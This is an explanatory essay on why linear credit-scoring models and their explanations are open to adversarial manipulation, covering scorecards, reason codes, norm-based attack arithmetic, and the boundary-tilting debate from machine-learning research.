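# Why linear models are vulnerable to adversarial manipulation, and what that means for explaining high-stakes decisions

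## Linear models, their explanations and the ways to tamper with them

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each fact about a case by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Lenders have long used such models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) traces statistical credit scoring to a 1941 study of instalment loans. It dates the industry's general move to logistic regression, the most common linear model in lending today, to the 1990s.

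Because a linear model's output is a weighted sum, a lender can state exactly how much an applicant's income counted for them and how much their debt counted against them. The same information shows people how to change the result. Machine learning researchers call an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a model's decision an adversarial example. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see made neural networks mislabel pictures. A loan application contains far fewer numbers than a photograph, but the applicant supplies or influences many of them and has money at stake. If changing a few entries can turn a refusal into an approval, or if a lender can adjust the weights behind its stated reasons, those reasons may be less reliable than they seem.

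### The score and the cut-off

Let x stand for an applicant's features, meaning the measured facts x₁ to xₙ, and let w stand for the weights. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant that shifts everybody's score by the same amount. The lender approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Because b is free, one can always put the cut-off at zero. The set of inputs that score exactly zero is the decision boundary.

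Logistic regression is a standard way to find the weights when the outcome is yes or no, such as repaid or defaulted. It treats the score as the logarithm of the odds of repayment and converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training searches for the w and b that make the recorded outcomes of past borrowers most likely. The probability follows a curve, but it always rises with the score, so the ranking of applicants and the final decision depend only on the linear sum. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that the weights are readable because, with everything else held constant, one more unit of a feature multiplies the odds by e raised to its weight.

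Suppose a lender scores applicants on five features. It measures each in standard deviations from the average applicant, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Two of the features are the debt-to-income ratio, which compares an applicant's debts with their earnings, and card utilisation, which is the share of their card limits in use. The constant b is zero, and the lender approves any applicant who scores 0 or more.

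| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.32 |
| Card utilisation | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.27 |
| Length of credit history | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| Recent late payments | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | −0.65 |

The lender refuses this applicant, although every value in the file lies within half a standard deviation of the average. A score of −0.65 means that the applicant's odds of repaying are about 52% of those of someone exactly on the cut-off.

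### From weights to points and reasons

A scorecard is a linear model in a form that people can add up by hand. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, goes through the usual steps of building one with a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The analyst first defines default, here as a payment more than 90 days late, and then divides each feature into ranges called bins. Each bin's value, called its weight of evidence, is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of all good borrowers who fall into the bin to the share of all defaulters who do. In one trial binning, borrowers with a monthly income of up to 2,692 defaulted 8.8% of the time, which gave that bin a value of −0.30, while those with incomes of 9,900 or more defaulted 4.4% of the time, which gave theirs +0.45. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each feature, using these values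 in place of the raw figures.

The last step converts the score into points. Poretschkin scales the card so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment, which makes one unit of score equal to 20/ln 2, or about 29 points. The applicant in the example falls 19 points short. The debt-to-income ratio lowers the total by 9 points, card utilisation by 8 and income by 3, while the length of credit history raises it by 1.

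Poretschkin's sample card shows how uneven the steps can be. The lowest and highest income bins differ by 9 points, while a single payment 30 to 59 days late lowers the score by 21. Binning also makes the card linear in its points but only roughly linear in the raw figures. An income of 6,900 gets no more points than one of 5,100, but an income just over 7,000 gets 3 more. An applicant whose income is missing gets 2 points, more than anyone with a recorded income of 7,000 or less. This accurately reflects the data, in which borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than average, but a low earner who knew this could gain points by leaving the income line blank.

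To produce reason codes, the main reasons it gives for a refusal, a lender sorts the contributions and reports the most negative. The applicant in the example would read that debts are too high relative to income and that card balances are too high relative to limits. Low income would come third, with a much smaller contribution. Late payments have the heaviest weight in the model but do not appear, because this applicant's record is average and the weight is multiplied by zero. A reason code therefore depends on the weight, the value and the point of comparison, which here is the average applicant. A lender that instead compared each feature with its best attainable value could rank the reasons differently for the same score.

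### Explanations that are sums

A linear model is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own workings can serve as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied afterwards to a model that is hard to read. The difference matters for faithfulness, which is whether an explanation states what the model actually used. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how post-hoc messages about a secret credit score can confuse the person who gets them. For example, a consumer is praised for low card usage but also warned that having fewer than five accounts looks risky, which leaves it unclear whether to use more credit or less. With the full table of points, the consumer could look up how each change would affect the score.

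Several well-known kinds of explainable model, and two popular explanation methods, come down to the same sort of sum.

| Model or method | What it adds up | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Points for the bin into which each feature falls | Makes the decision |
| Sparse risk score | A few small whole numbers, usually for yes/no conditions | Makes the decision |
| Generalised additive model | The height of one curve per feature | Makes the decision |
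| LIME | Weighted features, in a simple model fitted around one case | Explains another model |
| SHAP | One share of the prediction per feature | Explains another model |

Sparse risk scores are the simplest linear models. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives an example in which a lender assigns 5 points for high card utilisation, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for low age, and flags anyone with 6 or more. The lender would flag an applicant who meets the first two conditions, since they have 8 points. SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk are methods that learn whole-number scores like these directly from data.

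A generalised additive model replaces each product of weight and feature with a curve, giving β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The effect of income can then flatten at high incomes, but each feature still contributes separately. The explainable boosting machine, which Schwartz and colleagues tested on loan data, is a recent version that can also include terms for pairs of features.

LIME and SHAP explain decisions made by another model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a single case, examines the complex model's predictions for similar cases, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to those predictions. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For a linear model, with absent features set to their averages,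 the order makes no difference, and each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. For the applicant above, SHAP would return exactly the contributions in the first table. For a complex model, the sum only summarizes a different calculation, and a lender can deliberately deceive both methods.

Decision trees and rule lists are also interpretable, but they do not add up feature contributions as linear models do. A tree sorts applicants through a series of yes/no tests, and a rule list applies the first if-then rule that fits. Neither assigns a feature a fixed number of points, so card utilisation may decide the outcome on one branch of a tree and have no effect on another. Boosted trees, the main alternative to logistic regression in credit scoring, do add up the outputs of many trees, but each tree can combine several features, so the total does not split neatly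 into one contribution per feature.

Even in a truly linear model, the weights need careful reading. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that weights lose much of their meaning when features depend on one another. The weight on income, for example, describes a change in income with everything else held constant, which rarely happens because a raise also improves the debt-to-income ratio. Weights also depend on which features the analyst includes. In an example from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

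### How much of lending is still linear

Recent papers on credit risk agree that logistic regression remains the norm. Schwartz and colleagues call it and its close relatives dominant in models of default. Kanziga and colleagues write that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) calls it the industry standard, citing its simplicity and the ease of justifying it to regulators. However, these are papers about method, and none of them bases its claim on a count of lenders.

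Credit bureaus' own statements are firmer evidence, at least for Germany. CRIF's *FAQs about self disclosure* names logistic regression as the bureau's method. SCHUFA, the country's largest bureau, uses logistic regression and boosted trees. It has also introduced a score that consumers can work out for themselves, which Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* dates to 17 March 2026. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. According to SCHUFA's *Payment disruption criteria*, a person with no recorded payment default gets 264 points on that criterion. Somebody who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had adopted the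 new one, with a transition period until the end of 2028.

Banks are also adopting other models, but figures on how many are hard to reconcile. Schwartz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority figure of 54% of European banks using AI for credit scoring in November 2024. But ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) counted ten such banks among its 13 participants and said these were about two thirds of the large institutions that report such models in production, which implies a total of only about fifteen. The two surveys can hardly be counting the same thing. Part of the reason may be that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, as Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) mention in *AI's impact on banking*. The workshop banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, often alongside their older tools. They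 were a small group chosen because they used AI, so they cannot show what a typical lender does. In the United States, FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) reports that uncertainty about regulators' expectations has affected the adoption of machine learning, particularly at smaller and mid-sized banks.

An argument about linear models therefore applies to a large part of regulated lending, and a good deal of the rest lies outside it.

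### Who can tamper with what

In evasion, an applicant changes the inputs at the time of the decision, while the model stays the same. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) examines such attacks on models for peer-to-peer loans, but evasion does not require a computer. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending as before. This is gaming, because their ability to repay stays the same. Paying off debt would also raise the score, but it counts as improvement because it would also make repayment more likely. Applicants can do either only with changeable features, which are those they can alter or misreport without too much expense or effort, such as a card balance but not the length of a credit history.

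Poisoning is tampering with the past records the lender uses to train the model. The culprit might be an insider, a data supplier, or a group of borrowers who build up misleading repayment histories. Unlike an altered application, which affects one decision, altered training data can shift the model's weights and so change the scores and reason codes of people who had no part in the tampering.

The lender, or the firm that sells it the model, can also tamper with the model or the explanation of it. Either might choose weights that produce the same decisions but more presentable reasons, or describe a model other than the one in use. This misleads applicants and regulators, whereas the lender bears the loss when applicants game their inputs.

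### The argument

Much of the support for a general case against relying on linear explanations was already in Lipton's essay, which pointed out that borrowers can game their scores and that a model's weights change with the choice of features. Applicants use such explanations to learn what to change, lenders to defend their decisions, and regulators to look for unlawful grounds. The strongest version of the case is as follows.

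1. Linear scores are easy to move. Small changes to several features, each in the direction that its weight favours, add up and can carry an applicant across the cut-off.
2. People can make such changes in credit, mortgage and similar decisions, and they do.
3. The explanation is open to tampering too. Somebody with control over the training data or the model can alter the weights, and so the stated reasons, even where the decisions stay the same.
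4. An explanation can carry the weight that people place on it in a high-stakes decision only if neither the score nor the stated reasons are easy to manipulate.

Conclusion: the explanation that a linear model provides cannot carry the weight that people place on it in high-stakes decisions.

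## Why small changes add up in a linear score

In a linear model, the effect of changing several inputs at once is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. If the refused applicant's income rises by 0.1 standard deviations, that adds 0.05 to the score, whatever happens to the card balance. Because the effects don't interact, anyone who knows the weights can work out by hand which change of a given size moves the score most.

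### The worst change of a given size

Suppose that an applicant can move each of the n features by at most e, up or down. Call the changes δ₁ to δₙ. The new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

so the score moves by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term in this sum involves only one feature, and no term can exceed e times the size of its weight. A term reaches that limit when the applicant moves the feature by the full e in the direction that its weight favours, which is up for a positive weight and down for a negative one. The best attack is therefore δ = e·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces every weight with +1 or −1. It raises the score by

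e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = e‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, is the L1 norm of w.

For the applicant in the loan example, the sizes of the weights add up to 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 3.8. The score is 0.65 short of the cut-off, so the applicant needs to move each feature by 0.65/3.8, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Income and length of credit history go up by that amount, while the debt-to-income ratio, card utilisation and late payments go down by the same amount. None of the five new figures would look unusual by itself, but the changes together turn the refusal into an approval.

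A real applicant can change only some features. If those are income, the debt-to-income ratio and utilisation, their weights add up to 2.2, and each feature has to move by 0.65/2.2, or 0.30 standard deviations. Suppose one standard deviation is 2,000 a month for income, 12 percentage points for the debt-to-income ratio and 30 points for utilisation. The applicant then needs about 590 more in monthly income, a debt-to-income ratio 3.5 points lower and utilisation 9 points lower. These changes are noticeable but plausible, and raising the income figure already lowers the debt-to-income ratio by part of the required amount.

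### Distance to the decision boundary

The limit on a change can apply to each feature separately, to the straight-line length of the whole change (the L2 norm), or to the sum of the absolute changes across all features (the L1 norm). The most effective attack is different for each type of limit.

| What is limited to e | Best attack | Score moves by | Needed with all five features | Needed with the three changeable ones |
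|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | Move every feature by e | e × sum of the weights' sizes | 0.65/3.8 = 0.17 | 0.65/2.2 = 0.30 |
| Straight-line length (L2) | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | e × L2 norm of the weights | 0.65/1.82 = 0.36 | 0.65/1.30 = 0.50 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | Move only the feature with the heaviest weight | e × largest weight | 0.65/1.2 = 0.54 | 0.65/0.9 = 0.72 |

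The last two columns give the applicant's distance to the decision boundary under each norm. In every row, this distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights w. The dual norm is the L1 norm of w when the change is measured by its largest entry, the largest absolute entry of w when it is measured by the sum of absolute changes, and the straight-line length of w when it is measured by straight-line length. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) states the general rule that a change of size e can reverse a linear decision if and only if e times the dual norm of w is at least as large as the absolute value of the score.

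A score alone therefore does not show how close someone is to the cut-off. Doubling b and every weight would double the applicant's score to −1.3 without changing any decision or any distance in the table.

Which row matters depends on which changes the applicant can make easily. Someone who can change many entries a little, by rounding each in their own favour, is in the first row. Someone who can make one large change, such as having a relative pay off a card, is in the last. In that row, the largest weight determines how far a change of a given size can move the score, so a model that spreads its weight evenly over many features is harder to beat with one big change. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) confirms this in security applications, where classifiers trained to keep their largest weight small could drastically outperform standard ones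 when attackers altered only a few inputs.

In the loan example, the late-payment record is the single feature that needs the smallest change, 0.54. But late payments come in whole numbers and somebody else records them, so the applicant probably has to change utilisation instead, by 0.72, or about 22 percentage points on the assumed scale.

### Why the attack needs no search

For most kinds of model, an attacker has to find a good change by trial and error or by following the slope of the model's output. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, because one more unit of a feature always adds that feature's weight to the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a quick attack on neural networks that moves every input by a small amount e, up or down depending on the sign of the slope. The attack is approximate for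 a neural network, because the slope changes along the way, but exact for logistic regression. No other change that moves each input by at most e increases the logistic regression's error more.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives an exact formula for a change twice the minimum needed to reach the boundary, which moves an input as far past the boundary as it was short of it. Changing each feature by 0.34 standard deviations instead of 0.17 would move the applicant's score from −0.65 to +0.65, so the approval would look as clear as the refusal had.

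The best direction is also the same for every applicant, because e·sign(w) does not depend on x. Rejected applicants differ only in how far they have to move in that direction to be approved. If the limit applies to each feature separately, an attacker needs to know only the signs of the weights. Most of these are easy to guess in lending, where higher income raises the score and more debt lowers it.

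On a scorecard with bins, a change counts only if it crosses the edge of a bin, such as an income of 7,000 on Poretschkin's sample card. The points still add up, so the attacker looks up the best bin within reach for each feature. For people just below an edge, the smallest sufficient change can be much smaller than the smooth formula suggests, while for everyone else it can be larger.

### Coordinated changes against random ones

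Application data always contain errors, but these don't constantly reverse decisions because random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by e. The change in the score then averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is e‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

In the loan example, ‖w‖₂ is 1.82, so randomly moving each feature up or down by 0.17 typically shifts the score by about 0.31, less than half of what the applicant needs. Only one of the 32 possible combinations of up and down moves across the five features raises the score by the full 0.65.

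The gap between the worst case and random noise widens as inputs are added. With n weights of average size m, the worst-case change moves the score by e·m·n. If the weights are all about equally large, random noise moves it by roughly e·m·√n. The ratio is √n, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of a small image and about 2 for five features.

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal in size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that when the limit applies to each input separately, the ratio is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the model uses only one input, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1, because there are no changes to coordinate across inputs. For weights that point in a random direction, it approaches 0.8√n as the number of inputs n grows, which is about 22 for 784 inputs. In the loan example, it is 3.8/1.82, or about 2.1.

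When the limit is on a change's straight-line length, linear classifiers withstand random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of input features, regardless of the weights. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove this in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. In their example with artificial images of 2,500 pixels, a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest change that could fool it.

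Partial control lies in between. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), an attacker who can choose freely within k randomly selected directions out of n needs a change about √(n/k) times as large as one who controls all n. For three directions out of five, that factor is 1.3. The loan applicant's factor is 0.50/0.36, or 1.4, which is slightly higher because the applicant can't change the feature with the heaviest weight.

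If a lender tests its model by adding random errors to old applications and few decisions change, it has learned little about what a deliberate applicant could do. The test underestimates how far such an applicant could move the score, by a factor of about 2 with 5 features and as much as 5.5 with 30.

### The linear explanation and its digit test

This arithmetic, called the dot-product argument after the product w·x, became well known through a dispute about why neural networks mislabel slightly altered pictures. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that linear behaviour was enough to cause the problem, while some other researchers blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

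"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the limited precision of digital images, which often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should ignore changes that small, but a linear classifier with enough inputs can't, because their effects add up. If every pixel changes by e in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by e·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. The paper compares this to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far more prominent.

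To test this on a very simple model, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered test images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the signs of the weights, it misclassified 99%.

A change of 0.25 is about 64 times as large as 1/255 and easy for people to see, so the result does not demonstrate the part of the argument about precision. The original paper's defence is that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a reader can still make out the digit. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, reran the test with a different model and found that some of the altered digits were ambiguous even to people. The test does show that a model which is right more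 than 98% of the time on ordinary cases can be wrong on nearly all of them after a coordinated change. High accuracy on past applicants is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist manipulation by future ones.

### The tilting boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that the number of inputs makes linear models vulnerable. Their main objection is that the dot-product argument covers only the change in the score, not how large that change is relative to the score itself. If an image has more pixels, w·δ grows, but w·x grows in the same proportion.

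They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels, which gave each image over 50 times as many pixels, and training a support vector machine (another way to find a linear classifier's weights) at each size. Both models misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Raising that to 99% took a change with a straight-line length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity later tested four sizes, from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36, and also found that the length needed was almost the same at each size after adjusting for the number of pixels.

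Tanay and Griffin also built an image classification problem on which a linear model with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained model gives no weight to the left half and weights the right half evenly. The only efficient way to change its decision is to turn the black half white, which produces an image that really belongs to the other class.

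Their own explanation is the angle of the boundary. The boundary is like a board standing upright on a table between two groups of coins. A coin has to slide across the table to reach the other side. If the board is tilted until it is almost flat, but still meets the table along the same line, it separates the same coins as before. But it now lies just above one of the groups, and a coin in that group can cross it with a tiny lift. The table stands for the directions in which real data vary, and the height above it for a direction in which they hardly vary.

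Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, put this into a formula. Let i and j be the average points of two classes with equally many members, and let θ be the angle between the weights and the straight line that joins i to j. Then

average distance to the boundary = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ

where cases on the wrong side count as negative distances. When θ is zero, the boundary stands upright and the distance is half the gap between the two averages. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the cosine approaches zero, and so does the distance.

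Such a tilt can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In an example from the 2016 paper, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards the low-variation direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of cases. If that direction is at right angles to the line between the averages, and the boundary has no other tilt, the average distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was at 9 degrees.

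#### What regularisation does to the angle

Tanay and Griffin attribute tilting, which gains so little, to overfitting, in which a model adapts to accidents in its training data. A few borrowers with excellent files default anyway, and a boundary that tilts far enough can sometimes classify even those correctly. Tilting toward directions in which the data barely vary helps because it leaves most other cases on the same side of the boundary.

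L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, limits the swing. Training minimises a loss that depends on the score, and the score equals the length of w times the distance to the boundary. If w is long, cases on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to the loss, so the few on the wrong side determine where the boundary goes. The L2 penalty makes w shorter. When w is short, the loss falls steadily with distance for every case, so training comes close to maximising the average distance, as an upright boundary does.

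On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin tried seven strengths of this regularisation. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest setting and 83 at the weakest, a change that by their formula would cut the average distance to about an eighth. Test errors were lowest in between, so the most accurate model was not the most resistant. Megyeri and his co-authors found the same trade-off and reported that robustness takes longer to reach than accuracy during training. An analyst who tunes a model for accuracy and stops training when accuracy levels off may therefore end up with a more fragile model than necessary.

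In the rerun of the original test, with L2 regularisation and starting weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, the error under the same attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Galloway and colleagues warn against judging a model by one such figure. An extreme L1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%, but they doubted that such a model would resist other kinds of change.

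The L2 penalty protects distances to the boundary only in the units used in training. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same spread before training, a common step, the test error fell slightly to 1.2%, but the angle, measured in the original pixels, rose to about 86 degrees. Pixels at the edge of the image, which hardly ever vary, had acquired enormous weights. This matters for lending because credit models often rescale their features in the same way, as the loan example does. The penalty then keeps applicants a fair number of standard deviations from the boundary, but an applicant may need a year's savings to change one feature by a standard deviation and only a phone call to change another by as much.

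### How far the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is narrower than it seems because enlarging a digit mostly copies existing pixels. Copies rise and fall together, so the spread of ordinary scores and the worst-case change both grow in proportion to n, and fragility stays about the same. If the new inputs are independent, an ordinary case is high on some and low on others, so their contributions partly cancel and the spread grows only with √n. The worst-case change still grows with n, so fragility increases with the number of inputs. The experiment with larger digits tests the case of copied pixels and cannot rule out this increase when inputs are independent.

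A result of Vilucchio and colleagues contains both effects. They study inputs that follow a bell curve. For a limit of e on each input and a cut-off at the average score, their calculation, applied to changes of any kind, gives the share of cases that an attacker can reverse as

2Φ(e‖w‖₁/s) − 1

where s is the standard deviation of the score and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number of inputs enters through ‖w‖₁. Tilting enters through s, because weights on directions in which the data hardly vary add to ‖w‖₁ but barely to s. They also compare two predictors that agree equally well with the truth and find that the one with its remaining weight on low-variance directions is the more vulnerable.

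Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason why a large number of inputs might cause the boundary to tilt. If the data vary in only a few directions, training fixes the boundary within those and leaves its angle in all the others essentially random. The more of these other directions there are, the more likely the boundary is to be badly tilted in at least one. However, the leftover angles are probably not random. An L2 penalty pushes unused weights to zero, and Tanay and Griffin found that their digit models never tilted towards directions in which the data did not vary at all, only towards those with a little variation to overfit.

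*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that neural networks became steadily easier to fool as image resolution rose. On one set of pictures, the average squared change needed to fool them at a resolution of 400 was about a fifteenth of that needed at 64. The study does not establish whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves, and the question remains open.

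A linear model can be fragile even when its boundary is not tilted. In the formula with the cosine, the distance can also be small because the two averages are close together. Fawzi and his co-authors give an extreme example in which each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines also have a very slightly lighter background. A linear model cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. The boundary of this model is not tilted, but a faint change in brightness still reverses every decision, and no other error-free linear model would be more robust.

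Credit data are somewhat like this, because people who repay and people who default look much alike on paper. Even in the lower-income group of Poretschkin's example, more than nine in ten borrowers repaid. Even the best linear model trained on such data will score many applicants near the cut-off.

### When a reversed decision is a mistake

We have not yet distinguished an applicant who fools the model from one who has become a better risk. Vilucchio et al. call an attack consistent if it changes the model's decision without changing the true score, which is the score the correct weights would give. In credit scoring, such an attack is gaming, while a change that also raises the true score is improvement.

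A consistent attack can use only the part of the model's weights that points in a different direction from the correct weights. The closer the two directions are, the larger the change the attack needs, and if they are identical, no such attack exists. Petersen and Zech reach the similar conclusion that an adversarial example is sure to exist whenever a case is further from the true boundary than from the model's. Under the assumptions of the 2025 paper, limited training data always leaves some difference in direction, so better estimates can reduce the opportunity for gaming but not eliminate it.

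This gives lenders some reassurance, but only about changes that really happen. If an applicant earns more and owes less, correct weights ensure that a higher score means a better risk. But an applicant who falsely reports those changes also gets a higher score, even with correct weights, without becoming any more likely to repay.

### A scorecard with 10 to 30 inputs

Most of the experiments described above used images or artificial data, so the claims below about credit are predictions. The dot-product argument gives specific figures if we assume that the features are independent and equally weighted, and that the cut-off is the average score. The last column shows how many applicants could reverse the decision on their application by changing every feature by a tenth of a standard deviation.

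| Inputs | Worst case compared with random noise | Share of applicants within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 times | 18% |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 25% |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 35% |
| 30 | 5.5 times | 42% |
| 784 | 28 times | over 99% |

A scorecard is therefore far less exposed than an image classifier. A change of this size could reverse almost any decision about an image, but on a scorecard it could reverse decisions only for applicants near the cut-off. That group also shrinks quickly when applicants can't alter some features. If they can alter only 10 of the 30, it falls from 42% of applicants to 14%. A loan officer can also read 30 entries one by one, which nobody does with pixels. However, each altered figure only has to be plausible, which is a looser condition than being invisible.

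On the tilting account, the number of inputs matters less than how much they overlap. Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces card utilisation with two versions of it, the figure on the latest statement and a three-month average, which have a correlation of 0.98. A weight of −0.45 on each would have the same effect as the old −0.9. Weights of −1.5 on the statement figure and +0.6 on the average would give nearly the same scores, since the two figures are almost always close together. The applicant, at 0.3 on both, scores −0.65 with either pair of weights.

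But with the lopsided pair, an applicant who only pays down the credit card just before the statement date needs a change of 0.43, compared with 0.72 on the original scorecard and 1.44 with the even pair. If every feature can change, the required change falls from 0.17 to 0.13.

Such a pair is less likely with more data. In a sample of 1,000 borrowers of whom 7% default, the typical error in each of these two weights would be around 0.6, so −1.5 and +0.6 would be unlucky but not extraordinary. With 150,000 borrowers, the typical error would be about 0.05. An L2 penalty would favour the even pair in either case. Under the tilting account, a large bureau's card with a dozen distinct criteria should therefore be about as sturdy as the overlap between good and bad borrowers allows. A small lender's card with ten overlapping criteria could be less sturdy than a careful card with thirty. Opposite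 signs on two features that measure nearly the same thing are a warning that anyone can spot in the table of weights.

If a lender adds, say, ten independent features to a well-regularised scorecard, the dot-product argument implies that small changes could alter the decision for more applicants, while Tanay and Griffin's position implies that little should change. A lender could check which is right for its own scorecard by calculating ‖w‖₁/s before and after adding the features, which takes only the weights and a file of past scores.

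## Whether other kinds of model resist better

A linear model can be vulnerable but no more vulnerable than the alternatives. A lender considering replacing its scorecard with boosted trees or a neural network needs evidence that compares them, and that evidence is much weaker than the evidence that linear models are vulnerable.

### The case against a constant slope

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that linear models are worse at resisting manipulation. Ideally, a small change to an applicant's file would hardly change the score, but good and bad risks would still get very different scores. A linear score can't do both, because its slope is the same everywhere. Halving the weights halves the effect of a small change, but it also halves the gap between any two applicants' scores. A nonlinear score can be flat around each applicant and steep in the empty space between groups. A large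 enough neural network can approximate almost any function, so a network with this shape exists, although ordinary training may not find it.

However, changing a decision means crossing the boundary, and the slope alone does not determine how far away that is. If a lender should approve one applicant and refuse another, the boundary that best protects both decisions runs halfway between them, and a linear model can put it there. A nonlinear model has an advantage only if the best boundary bends. It does in Fawzi and his co-authors' example of vertical and horizontal lines, where a linear model has to rely on a faint difference in background brightness. A nonlinear model could use the direction of the line, so an attacker would have to alter the line itself. In lending, the boundary might bend if high card balances were a bad sign for people with low incomes but not for people with high ones.

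### Tests on neural networks

Small changes fool trained neural networks too. Goodfellow's explanation was that networks behave too much like linear models, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist of linear pieces, each with its own constant slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every boundary between pieces along a straight line between two inputs. They found that the line between an image and its altered version crossed many pieces, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were strictly true. On one set of images, a typical line in the direction of the attack crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

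Another test covered a looser version of the explanation, in which the pieces differ but have roughly the same slope. On average, the slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250%. The attacks still succeeded, because moving each pixel by the sign of its slope can work even when the slope's size is badly wrong. Bending alone therefore does not protect a model.

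Networks trained to withstand attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along these lines than ordinary networks. This could mean that linearity improves robustness. It also fits Goodfellow's picture of flat areas with steep slopes between them, because a score that is flat around an image has few bends there. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces causes the robustness or results from it.

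Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran a second, less informative test in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained digit-recognition networks with different penalties on large weights, assuming that smaller weights make a network less linear. The penalty had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack, but networks with larger weights were more confident in their wrong answers. Larger weights can raise even a linear model's confidence without moving its boundary, so the experiment may have measured the scale of the networks' scores rather than their linearity.

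### Predictive but fragile features

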